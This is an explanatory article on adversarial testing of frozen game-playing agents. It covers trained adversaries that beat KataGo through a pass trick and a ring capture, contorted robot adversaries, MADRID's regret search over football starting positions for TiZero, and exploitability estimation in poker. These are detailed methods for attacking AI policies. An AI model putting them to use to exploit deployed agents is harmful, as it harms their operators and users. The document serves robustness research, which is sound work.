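# Diverse vulnerabilities of pretrained multi-agent policies and how to search for them

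## Fixed game agents and the ways to make them fail

Adversarial testing of game-playing agents is the search for opponents and game situations that defeat an agent whose training has ended. Since about 2017, programs have learned Go, chess, video-game football and other competitive games largely by playing against themselves. The best Go and chess programs beat every human. Yet some of these self-trained programs lose almost every game to an opponent that researchers trained to beat them, or blunder in positions where a beginner would see the right move. Methods for finding such failures range from training a single opponent to quality-diversity search, which collects many different failures in an archive.

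### The games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, but programs score the board automatically. This difference matters for one of the best-known attacks. The usual target is KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

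The computer Deep Blue beat the human world chess champion in 1997, and engines have grown stronger since. Many experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so strong engines draw often, and a loss from a level position is a clear sign of a mistake.

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a physics-based football simulator with eleven players a side, offside, cards and corners. A match lasts 3,000 frames at ten frames a second, and at each step an agent picks one of 19 actions, such as running in a given direction, making a particular kind of pass, shooting or sliding into a tackle. The opponent can be a rule-based bot of adjustable difficulty or a trained agent. One agent can control a whole team, or a separate agent can control each player, and *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes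 both arrangements. TiZero, the football agent most relevant to diverse search, uses a separate agent for each of ten players, while the game's own software controls the goalkeeper. Its developers trained it for 45 days on a large computing cluster.

Go and chess have no randomness, so a tester can recreate a position exactly. The football simulator is random by default, so the same shot from the same spot may go in or miss. A tester therefore has to replay a situation several times before calling it a weakness.

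### Policy, reward and value

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. It maps each state of the game to an action, or to a probability for every possible action, and in modern agents a neural network usually computes it. The reward is a number that the game returns to the agent. In Go the agent receives 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, only at the end of the game. In football it receives 1 for each goal scored and −1 for each goal conceded. All three games are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In football, teammates also cooperate with each other.

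Value is the expected total reward. Write V(A, B) for what policy A collects on average against policy B:

V(A, B) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is A's reward at step t, E is the average over all the ways the game may go, and γ is a factor no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a zero-sum game V(B, A) = −V(A, B). With γ = 1, a Go policy that wins 97 games in 100 against some opponent and loses the other three has a value of 0.94 against it. A position also has a value, the expected result from there on, which most Go programs estimate with a network.

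### What self-play covers and what it leaves out

Self-play means training an agent in games against itself or its earlier versions. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built at DeepMind, is the standard case. Its network takes in a position and puts out a probability for each move, p, and a predicted result, v. Training begins with random weights. The program plays both sides of a game, using a search to pick the moves, and then adjusts the network to reduce

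(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the prediction v towards the actual result z, and the second pulls the move probabilities p towards π, the moves that the search preferred. The improved network then plays the next games. Within four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess engine, and after full training it lost none of 100 match games against it.

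Training visits only a tiny fraction of a game's possible states. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess states at about 10⁴⁷, and the figure for Go is about 10¹⁷². The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on 57 million games and 2.9 billion rows of data. Even if every row held a different position, training visited fewer than one in 10¹⁶² of Go's states.

The raw ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, since any network that plays well must generalise from seen positions to unseen ones. Which positions appear in training matters more. In self-play, both sides choose moves by nearly the same rule, so the opponents are alike, and plans to which the rule gives almost no probability rarely appear, however well they might work.

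In theory, idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing alone, and no opponent can exploit such a policy. Real training does not reach this equilibrium and can go in circles. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, notes that a self-play agent may forget how to beat its own earlier versions. Including old versions as opponents helps with forgetting, but those opponents still come from the agent's own training. The simulated robots that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked in *Adversarial Policies* had trained against randomly chosen old opponents, and most of them still lost to a specially trained one.

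Unfamiliar play alone is seldom enough to beat an agent, though. Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These won less than 1% of the time in sumo wrestling and in a game of blocking a runner, but 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shootout. In most of these games, a tester has to search for an opponent or situation that makes the agent fail.

### Tree search and visits

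Go and chess programs rarely play the network's first choice, because they look ahead before each move. The usual method for programs of the AlphaZero type is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts from the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every step the move c with the highest score

average value of c + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

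where P(c) is the network's probability for the move, N and n(c) count the positions already in the tree below the present position and below c (each including its own starting point), and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns the search picks the move that looks worst for the player whose decision it is. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the result enters the averages. After a set number of rounds the program plays a move that it has examined often. That number of examined positions is the program's visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional and that beyond about 128 visits it is superhuman, an estimate they reached by chaining together ratings from different programs and human players.

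The visit count is part of the agent being tested. KataGo with one visit and KataGo with 4,096 visits run the same network but are different policies of very different strength. Search counts also do not compare well across engines. AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Search does not fix every fault in the network, because a move with a tiny P(c) gets few visits. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows a position in which KataGo, after 50 rounds of search, had still not recognised a move that captures a large group, because its network had given that move almost no probability.

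### The target stays fixed and something else varies

The agent under test is the target, which many researchers call the victim. Its policy stays frozen throughout. Gleave and colleagues defend this as realistic because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. Freezing also makes testing much easier. A frozen agent can lose the same way indefinitely, whereas a human who has fallen for a trick twice will probably not fall for it again. And because the target's behaviour no longer changes, the tester can treat it as part of the environment, which reduces the two-player game to a one-player problem that can be tackled with ordinary reinforcement learning.

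A tester can make a fixed agent fail by changing its opponent. In the Go case, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, an agent built to beat one particular target. It starts from the empty board and can only place stones or pass, like any other player. It steers the game until KataGo has built a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the ring. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Losing to a stronger Go player would not expose a weakness in KataGo, so Wang and colleagues checked that the adversary loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily, and that training it took less than 14% of KataGo's own computing budget.

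Alternatively, the tester can change the state from which play begins. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) does this to TiZero with a method called MADRID. Each starting state, or level, is a list of coordinates for the twenty outfield players and the ball. Play ends at a goal or after 128 steps. From some levels, a TiZero player shoots into its own net, while other policies controlling the same team from the same positions counterattack and often score. Comparing two policies from the same level helps show whether a bad result comes from a bad decision or a bad situation. MADRID measures weakness by regret, which is based on the gap between the two policies' results.

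One objection to failures of this sort is that the situation might never arise. Wang and colleagues raise it against Lan and colleagues, who add one or two pointless stones to a Go position and then let the program move. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, so the altered record implies that KataGo has just played a poor move, and an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have simpler ways to win. Football levels with randomly shifted players are open to a similar doubt. The objection casts doubt on whether an opponent could exploit these flaws in a real match. It is a much weaker argument against using such positions for diagnosis, because a policy that shoots at its own goal has something wrong with it wherever the players stand.

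The broadest test changes the opponent and the starting state together. Samvelyan considers an agent in a two-player zero-sum game robust if it performs well against any opponent in any variation of the environment. In his experiments with laser tag and car racing, the opponent that was hardest on average and the level that was hardest on average did not form the hardest pair, so searching for each separately can miss the worst case. MADRID varies both, but it searches freely only over levels and draws its opponents from a fixed list of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three built-in bots.

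### What the tester needs to have

Some methods need only black-box access, meaning that the tester can play the target as often as necessary and see what it does, but cannot look inside it. Gleave and colleagues worked this way. MADRID needs only the goals in short matches from the target itself, but its reference opponents are 48 saved versions of the agent from the middle of its training, which an outsider would not normally have.

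Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker has more access, which they call gray-box access. The attacker can feed any position to the target's network and read its output, but cannot see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this access. Their adversary queries KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its own tree search. It also won some games against two other strong Go programs without access to their networks, beating Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, though it had never played against either in training.

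A tester with white-box access has the agent's weights and can use gradients to calculate how each small change to the input would shift the agent's choice of action. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports attacks of this type on agents that play Atari video games. The approach works well for images, where a pixel can change slightly. It fits Go badly because a point on the board either holds a stone or does not, so Lan and colleagues had to devise a search that doesn't use gradients.

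### Average strength and the worst case

Match results and ratings measure a target's average strength, the mean of V(target, B) over the opponents B it happened to meet. Worst-case strength is the minimum of V(target, B) over every possible B, and over every starting state if those may vary. AlphaZero's 100 games without a loss to Stockfish are evidence of average strength, and they provide little information about how it would do against an opponent that plays nothing like Stockfish. Average and worst-case strength can differ greatly. KataGo, for example, plays better than the best humans on average but loses more than 97% of its games against one adversary.

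An adversary that wins reliably shows that its target has a weakness and gives a lower bound on the target's exploitability, the amount that the best possible opponent could gain. It does not show how many weaknesses the target has. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo, playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and lose on the automatic count. They then added a rule that forbids such passes, and that adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. A second round of training produced the ring-capturing adversary, whose method has nothing to do with passing. It also beats KataGo without the patch, so this weakness already existed when the first adversary was winning 99.9% of its games. The first search missed it because training rewards wins, and once one trick wins nearly every game, there is almost nothing left to gain from finding another.

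A failed search is weak evidence that an agent has no weaknesses. Wang and colleagues assume that KataGo has some, since perfect play in Go is out of reach, and treat the amount of compute needed to find them as the main unknown. Their passing adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and their ring-capturing adversary took 14%. The number of weaknesses found also depends on which ones the tester counts as different. MADRID sorts its levels by the ball's position, using 160 areas of the pitch, so the same misjudged pass could be counted in several neighbouring areas.

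## Measuring weakness: exploitability and regret

An adversary that wins 97% of its games gives a lower bound on its target's exploitability. The true value could be higher, because a stronger opponent may exist that nobody has trained. Game theory defines this worst case exactly, and poker researchers have worked on estimating it for many years. MADRID uses regret, which is measured in one game situation at a time and is one term in the game-theoretic calculation of exploitability.

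### Best response and equilibrium

A best response to a policy B is the policy A that maximises V(A, B), A's average result against B. It need not be good in general. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to an opponent who always plays rock is to always play paper, which loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all give the first player the same average result, the value of the game:

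v = max_A min_B V(A, B) = min_B max_A V(A, B)

In the first expression A commits to a policy and B picks the most damaging reply, while in the second B commits first. The order makes no difference in these games, so an equilibrium policy scores at least v on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors this policy plays each option a third of the time, and v is 0. The value is also 0 in Go or chess if the players play each colour equally often.

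### Exploitability and NashConv

The exploitability of a target T is what the best possible opponent wins against it, minus what that opponent's side of the game is worth anyway:

exploitability(T) = max_A V(A, T) − v

Suppose T plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.25. Rock averages 0 against T and scissors averages −0.25, so T's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

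The opponent in this formula has to be a best response. An equilibrium player would draw on average with someone who always plays rock, so the formula would not reveal the flaw. The notation in *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for poker programs, is ambiguous on this point because the star in its exploitability formula marks both equilibrium strategies and best responses elsewhere in its definitions. Here it has to mean a best response. For the same reason, zero exploitability does not mean the highest winnings. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) notes that a player who sticks to an equilibrium gives up the extra winnings a best response would get from a weak opponent.

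NashConv is a related measure for a pair of policies. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

NashConv(A, B) = [max_A′ V(A′, B) − V(A, B)] + [max_B′ V(B′, A) − V(B, A)]

In a zero-sum game, V(A, B) and V(B, A) cancel, so NashConv is the sum of the two best-response results. It is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium. When the rock-heavy player faces a copy of itself, NashConv is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

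Papers define exploitability differently. *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) divide NashConv by the number of players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses the larger of the two players' contributions to NashConv. Both definitions give 0.25 in this example, but they can differ when one player is much weaker than the other.

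The same 2026 paper notes that exploitability traditionally applies only to two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, an equilibrium is much harder to compute, and there is no single game value to subtract. Football has twenty-two players, but MADRID can treat it as a two-player game because each team counts as one player with one reward.

### Exact values stop at small games

A program can find a best response exactly by working backwards from the end of every possible game. When the adversary moves, the program takes the option with the highest value. When the target moves or a chance event occurs, it averages the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In poker, the adversary cannot see the target's cards, so it has to choose one action for all the hands the target might hold, weighing each hand by its likelihood.

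Computing exact best responses is routine in small games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* does this with linear programming, which avoids sampling errors. Its stated reason is that a brittle agent can score well against a fixed set of opponents by exploiting their quirks, yet be easy to beat.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) calculates the most that any player can win per hand against each of several simple test opponents in Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. The maximum is 2.375 against an opponent that acts at random and 3.208 against one labelled a pair bluffer, so a policy with a definite plan can be more exploitable than random play. The paper also divides an agent's winnings by this maximum, which gives a fraction between 0 and 1 that can be compared across opponents.

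The largest poker variant for which researchers have computed exact exploitability is two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. It is far larger than Leduc, with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and the exact calculation has been feasible since 2011. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to their whole stack, has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. A machine that processed 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 10¹⁴² seconds. Go is larger still. For these games, researchers have to replace the maximum over all opponents with the best opponent they can find.

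### Local best response

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) proposed a way to find such an opponent in no-limit hold'em with little computation. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold, call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. Amounts are measured in big blinds, and one big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Each player starts a hand with 200 big blinds.

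Local best response is a program that plays ordinary hands against the target and works out each move during play. It needs the target's action probabilities to track which cards the target may be holding. At the start, every pair of cards that does not clash with the program's own is equally likely. Each time the target acts, the program uses Bayes' rule to compute the exact new probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each possible hand by how often the target would take that action with it, then rescales so that everything sums to 1. If the target always raises with two aces but raises only one time in ten with a seven and a two, a raise makes the aces ten times as likely relative to the seven and two as they were before.

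On its own turn, the program assumes that nobody will bet again after the present move. It goes through all the public cards that could still come and computes w, its chance of winning the hand. If c is the number of chips it must add to stay in, a call is worth

w · pot − (1 − w) · c

For a raise of a chips, the program first computes f, the chance that the target folds, and w′, its chance of winning against the hands that the target would not fold. The raise is worth

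f · pot + (1 − f) · [w′ · (pot + a) − (1 − w′) · (c + a)]

Folding is worth 0, and the program plays the most valuable option. If the pot holds 100 chips, there is nothing to call and w is 0.3, checking is worth 30. If a bet of 100 makes the target fold 70% of the time, and the program wins 10% of the time when the target does not fold, the bet is worth 70 + 0.3 × (0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 100) = 49. The program bluffs because this target folds too often.

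The average winnings over many hands estimate exploitability. Lisý and Bowling first checked this estimate on targets that ignore their cards. Against a player who always calls, the best plan is to wait for all the public cards and bet everything when the chance of winning is above one half. That happens in half the hands, and the bet then wins three quarters of the time, so the average gain is ½ × (¾ − ¼) = ¼ of the stack, or 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won nothing when it could only fold or call. It won 34 big blinds a hand when it could also bet the size of the pot or its whole stack in any round, and 49 when it could make those bets only in the last two rounds. It won less with the early bets because it greedily bet everything as soon as it was a slight favourite, and the remaining cards could then go against it.

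Lisý and Bowling used local best response to test programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. Programs of this type compute an approximate equilibrium for a smaller game, which treats similar hands as the same hand and allows only a few bet sizes, and then apply that policy to the full game. In matches, the top three programs of 2016 were within 0.024 big blinds a hand of each other, but local best response beat the competition programs in the study by several big blinds a hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds a hand on average, so every one of these programs did worse against local best response than it would have done by always folding. Most of the losses came from grouping similar hands, and less from the missing bet sizes.

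Local best response relies on a poker-specific rule of thumb about the rest of the hand, and its estimates depend heavily on which bets it is permitted to make. In Lisý and Bowling's experiments, estimates for the same program ranged from 0.496 to 3.763 big blinds a hand. A later group's estimates for another policy ranged from −0.867 to 0.046. A negative figure means that local best response lost to its target, so it is not evidence of a weakness.

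### Learning a best response with search

Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability*, replaced the rule of thumb with a trained network and the one-move calculation with tree search. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, freezes the target, which leaves a one-player problem. The optimal policy for that problem is a best response, so reinforcement learning can look for it without special knowledge of poker.

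Before each move, the adversary runs a fixed number of search rounds. It starts each round by drawing the target's hidden cards from the probabilities implied by the target's past actions, using the same Bayesian calculation as in local best response. This step is unnecessary in chess and Go, where nothing is hidden. The adversary then moves down the search tree, choosing its own moves by the same kind of score as AlphaZero and taking the target's moves from the target's actual policy. It also evaluates new positions and trains its network as AlphaZero does. Timbers and colleagues ran 100,000 training steps, compared with AlphaZero's 800,000, but each experiment still needed roughly 128 of Google's specialised chips to generate games.

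Unlike AlphaZero, which assumes its opponent will find good replies, ISMCTS-BR searches against the replies the target actually gives, so a move that any competent player would punish can still score well. The adversary must be able to query the target's policy. If that is slow or impossible, it can search against an imitation of the target, which weakens the adversary but doesn't invalidate its results.

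Timbers and colleagues first tested the method in cases where the exact value was available for comparison. Against a target that plays at random, it recovered 98% of that value in Leduc poker, 95% to 97% in three sizes of the card game Goofspiel, and 90% in limit hold'em. Against simple rule-based players, it recovered 99% or 100% in Leduc poker. The comparison with local best response in limit hold'em was mixed. The figures below are NashConv, summed over the two seats, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Always folding loses 1,500: 1,000 in the seat that posts the big blind and 500 in the other, where the forced bet is half as large.

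| Target | Exact value | Local best response | ISMCTS-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,310 | 2,270 |
| Acts at random | 8,800 | 5,690 | 7,960 |

Against the player who always calls, local best response finds 99% of the exact value and the learned adversary finds 97%. Local best response does well here because it correctly assumes that nobody will bet again. Against random play that assumption is false, and local best response finds only 65%, compared with 90% for the learned adversary. In no-limit hold'em, against a player who calls half the time and raises half the time, the learned adversary won 47.9 big blinds a hand, compared with 24.4 for the best earlier local best response result.

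These are easy targets, though. As Timbers and colleagues acknowledge, they behave the same way whatever has happened in the game, and noticing that someone always calls is much easier than finding one rare losing line in a strong program. Timbers and colleagues also tested several agents built on AlphaZero, and they report that the method can exploit strong agents that use search. These results can't be expressed as a percentage of the exact value, because no exact value is available for games of that size.

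### Every estimate is a lower bound

A trained adversary is one opponent among all possible opponents, so it cannot do better on average than the maximum over all of them:

V(trained adversary, T) ≤ max_A V(A, T)

Local best response also gives a lower bound on exploitability, because it plays legal poker. A large estimate therefore proves that the target is weak, but a small one could mean that the target is strong, that the adversary trained badly, or that the search had the wrong settings.

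Recent studies in large games vary in how carefully they handle this. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies systems of thousands of agents, trains three adversaries by different methods, keeps the best one, and measures its gain over 1,000 episodes. The result is still a lower bound, as the paper says, but it is less affected if one training method fails. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains adversaries against saved versions of Solly, an agent for the bidding game Liar's Poker. The adversaries earned about 1.0 per round, out of a possible 2, against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The paper takes the decline as evidence that Solly became harder to exploit, which is probably right. But earnings would also have fallen if Solly's weaknesses had merely become too hard for that kind of adversary to find, and KataGo's history is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

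In games where the only results are winning and losing, even an exact exploitability value would leave out a great deal. If a Go program always plays the same move in the same position, an opponent that has beaten it once as Black and once as White can win every later game by replaying those two, so the program's exploitability is 1. That program may be the strongest player in the world, with a single losing line for each colour, yet a program that resigns on its first move has the same exploitability. The lower bound of 0.94 on KataGo's exploitability is already close to the maximum of 1.

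Poker has stakes of different sizes, so its exploitability scale does not saturate in the same way. But ranking by exploitability can still give strange results. Lisý and Bowling found that always folding, a poor tournament strategy, is less exploitable than every competition program they tested. Exploitability measures how much a worst-case opponent can win, but not how many different ways there are to win it or in which game situations the target goes wrong.

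### Regret in a single situation

MADRID asks a narrower question, about one level at a time. Write V_θ(A, B) for the average result when play starts from level θ. The regret of target T in that level is

regret(θ) = V_θ(π*, T) − V_θ(T, T)

The first term is what the optimal policy π* achieves against T. The second is what T achieves from the same positions against a copy of itself. Subtracting the second term removes the effect of unfair starting positions, so there is no need to know the value v of the level, which nobody can compute for football.

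If π* is a best response to T, the formula becomes

regret(θ) = max_A V_θ(A, T) − V_θ(T, T)

This equals the first bracket of NashConv(T, T) for a game that begins at θ, so regret is what one team would gain by switching away from T while the other team keeps using it. The second bracket is the other team's gain, which corresponds to the regret of the level with the two teams' positions swapped.

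Here, "optimal" means the best response to the policy being evaluated. An equilibrium policy is also optimal in one sense, but using it would give the wrong regret. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is one of the worst policies. An equilibrium player averages 0 against it, and the rock player also gets 0 against a copy of itself, so the regret would be 0. The best response, paper, scores 1 against rock, so the correct regret is 1.

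Neither kind of optimal policy is available in football, so Samvelyan and colleagues substitute a reference policy R:

estimated regret(θ) = V_θ(R, T) − V_θ(T, T)

R cannot do better against T than a best response does, so this is also a lower bound, and it can be negative. R only has to handle this one situation better than T, so a varied collection of reference policies can be useful even if each is mediocre overall.

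A match from a level ends at the first goal, so its result for the team of interest is 1, 0 or −1. One match with the reference policy and one with TiZero in its place can combine in nine ways:

| | TiZero scores | No goal | TiZero concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference scores** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **No goal** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reference concedes** | −2 | −1 | 0 |

A regret of 1 can arise in two ways. Either the reference policy scores where TiZero misses its chance, or TiZero concedes against its own copy, through a defensive failure or an own goal, where the reference policy does not. The regret is the same in both cases, so a tester has to watch the match to tell them apart.

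Because the simulator is random, MADRID plays four matches of each kind and averages the results. Suppose the reference policy scores in three of its four matches and nobody scores in the other, for an average of 0.75. TiZero, from the same positions, concedes once and otherwise draws, for an average of −0.25. The estimated regret is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1. The maximum possible is 2. One level in the archive that Samvelyan and colleagues display reached 1.75, a difference of seven goals over four repeats. To produce that value, either the reference policy won all four matches while TiZero lost three and drew one, or the reference policy won three and drew one while TiZero lost all four. In that level, TiZero was losing to a copy of itself from positions where a weaker policy was winning.

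### How luck can look like weakness

Regret estimated from four matches is noisy. In a level where the reference policy and TiZero each score with probability 0.5 in each match, and otherwise nobody scores, the true regret is 0. The estimate is the difference between their goal counts divided by four, so it is at least 0.75 when the counts are 3–0, 4–0 or 4–1. Each policy has 16 equally likely sequences of results, giving 256 combinations, of which 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 9 produce one of these scores. The estimated regret is therefore at least 0.75 with probability 9/256, or 3.5%.

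That would be tolerable for a single test, but MADRID keeps the highest estimate it has found for each area of the pitch. It runs for 5,000 steps per reference policy over 160 areas. If each step tests just one level and the tests spread evenly, each area gets about 31 tries. The chance that at least one of 31 such levels looks like a serious weakness is

1 − (247/256)³¹ ≈ 0.67

The chance of a false find depends on how random the situation is. If both policies score only 10% of the time, the chance over 31 tries falls to about 7%. If every match ends in a goal and either team is equally likely to score it, a single try has a 37/256 chance of showing an apparent regret of 1 or more, and at least one of 31 tries almost certainly will. Scrambles in front of goal are probably closer to this second case than quiet midfield play is.

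A weak reference policy makes regret look too small, while choosing the maximum of many noisy estimates makes it look too large. The lower bound is guaranteed only for the true averages, so a regret stored in the archive can exceed the real one. Reporting the best of several trained adversaries carries the same risk, but the effect is tiny with 1,000 evaluation episodes, as in *Mean-Field Diffuser*.

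Luck is unlikely to explain most of MADRID's results. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran a version that draws fresh random levels and keeps the highest estimate for each area. This version could benefit from chance just as much, but its average regret ended up clearly lower than MADRID's. Individual levels could still have high estimates by chance, because the published algorithm never replays a stored level. With 40 new matches for each policy, the estimate in the coin-toss level above would have a standard deviation of 0.11, so a false regret of 0.75 would almost never survive. Retesting all 160 stored levels this way would take 12,800 short matches for each reference policy, about a third of the 40,000 that the search plays if it tests one level per step.

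## Training one adversary against a frozen agent

The most direct way to look for a weakness is to train a new agent solely to beat the target. Gleave and colleagues did this with simulated robots in 2019 and 2020, and Wang and colleagues with KataGo in 2022 and 2023. Their win rates apply to the agents of those years, and KataGo's developer has since added training meant to resist the Go attacks.

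### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues used published agents for four two-robot contests in a physics simulator. In one, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Another is a penalty shootout, and the other two are sumo matches, one between humanoid robots and one between four-legged "ants". Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

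Freezing the target turned training the adversary into a one-player problem, for which they used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It collects a batch of games, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The adversary got a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Each run lasted 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 to 1,360 million that the targets had trained for, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. They trained five adversaries against each target, with different random seeds, and kept the best.

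The best adversarial blocker won 86% of its games against the runner, while a normal blocker trained by self-play won 47%. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then "blindfolded" the runner by replacing its observations of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The normal blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but the blindfolded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning because training had found postures that make the runner's network choose bad actions when it observes them.

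The method worked less well in sumo, where a robot that falls loses immediately. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three humanoid targets fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less often than ordinary self-play opponents did. It did poorly against the four-legged ant robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that ants are harder to attack because the target observes only 15 numbers for its opponent's joint positions, instead of 24 with humanoids. This comparison is weak evidence at most, because ants also differ from humanoids in other ways, such as being harder to knock over.

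### Adapting the method to Go

KataGo is a much harder target than these robots. An agent that starts with random moves has essentially no chance of beating it by luck, so the agent would learn nothing from a reward for winning. Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's own training method, which follows AlphaZero's, to a frozen opponent.

The adversary plays against the frozen target, KataGo, instead of against itself, which Wang and colleagues call victim-play. It learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would train it to imitate KataGo.

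The adversary searches before each move, as AlphaZero does. Ordinary tree search uses one network to predict both players' moves, which makes sense when a program plays itself but would predict KataGo's replies badly. In adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), the adversary's turns in the tree go to the move with the highest score, by much the same formula as AlphaZero. On the target's turns, A-MCTS samples a reply from the move probabilities given by the target's network. The averages and counts in the formula leave out positions where the target is to move, unless the game has ended there, presumably because the adversary's network never trains on such positions.

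A-MCTS predicts the target's replies with the target's own network, so it favors traps, as does the search that Timbers and colleagues use. Suppose a move wins if the target misses the threat and loses if the target answers it, and the target's network gives a 95% probability to replies that miss it. A-MCTS values the move at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. Given enough visits, ordinary search would find the opponent's best reply and value the same move near −1.

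Wang and colleagues tried three versions of A-MCTS, which differ in how closely they predict the target:

- A-MCTS-S draws replies straight from the target's network. The prediction is nearly exact when the target plays without search, and too pessimistic about the target's strength when it searches.
- A-MCTS-S++ also copies a KataGo default, which is to average the network's output over rotated and mirrored copies of the board. This can make predicting the target up to eight times as expensive.
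- A-MCTS-R runs a whole search on the target's behalf every time the target has to reply. If the adversary uses 600 visits and the target 4,096, a single move by the adversary costs roughly 2.5 million visits.

A-MCTS-S, the version that uses the least compute, was good enough for training. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, A-MCTS-S++ did no better. A-MCTS-R clearly helped an early version of one adversary, but gave the final version no advantage in tests with up to 128 target visits. It may matter more against deeper search. Wang and colleagues found five games in which the adversary had a won position against KataGo at a million visits and then picked a losing move. A-MCTS-R found the right move in all five, needing between 10 and 100,000 visits of simulated search.

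The adversary's network starts from random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would need access that the attacker is assumed not to have, and might just produce a slightly stronger KataGo. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest target, and needs about 1/48 of the computation to evaluate a position. The adversary loses all its games at first but can still learn from them, because KataGo's training method also teaches the network to predict details such as which player will own each point of the board.

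The adversary gets its first wins through a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents. KataGo's developers publish old versions of its network, so the adversary can begin with a weak one and move to the next when it wins more than half its games. In the longer of the two main runs, it went through eleven networks playing without search. It then faced the strongest one with 2 visits, 4 visits and so on up to 131,072, and had to win 75% of its games at each of these stages before moving on. The late stages take a lot of computation because the target searches before each move. That run used 14% of the computation that went into KataGo's training but generated less than 2% as many games.

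### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor of a standard type), compared with at least 15,881 GPU-days for KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest and scatters a few weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The automatic scoring rules give an empty area to a player only if the area touches no stones of the other colour. The adversary therefore scores its corner, but KataGo gets nothing for the empty points in its much larger area because they touch stones of both colours.

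Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

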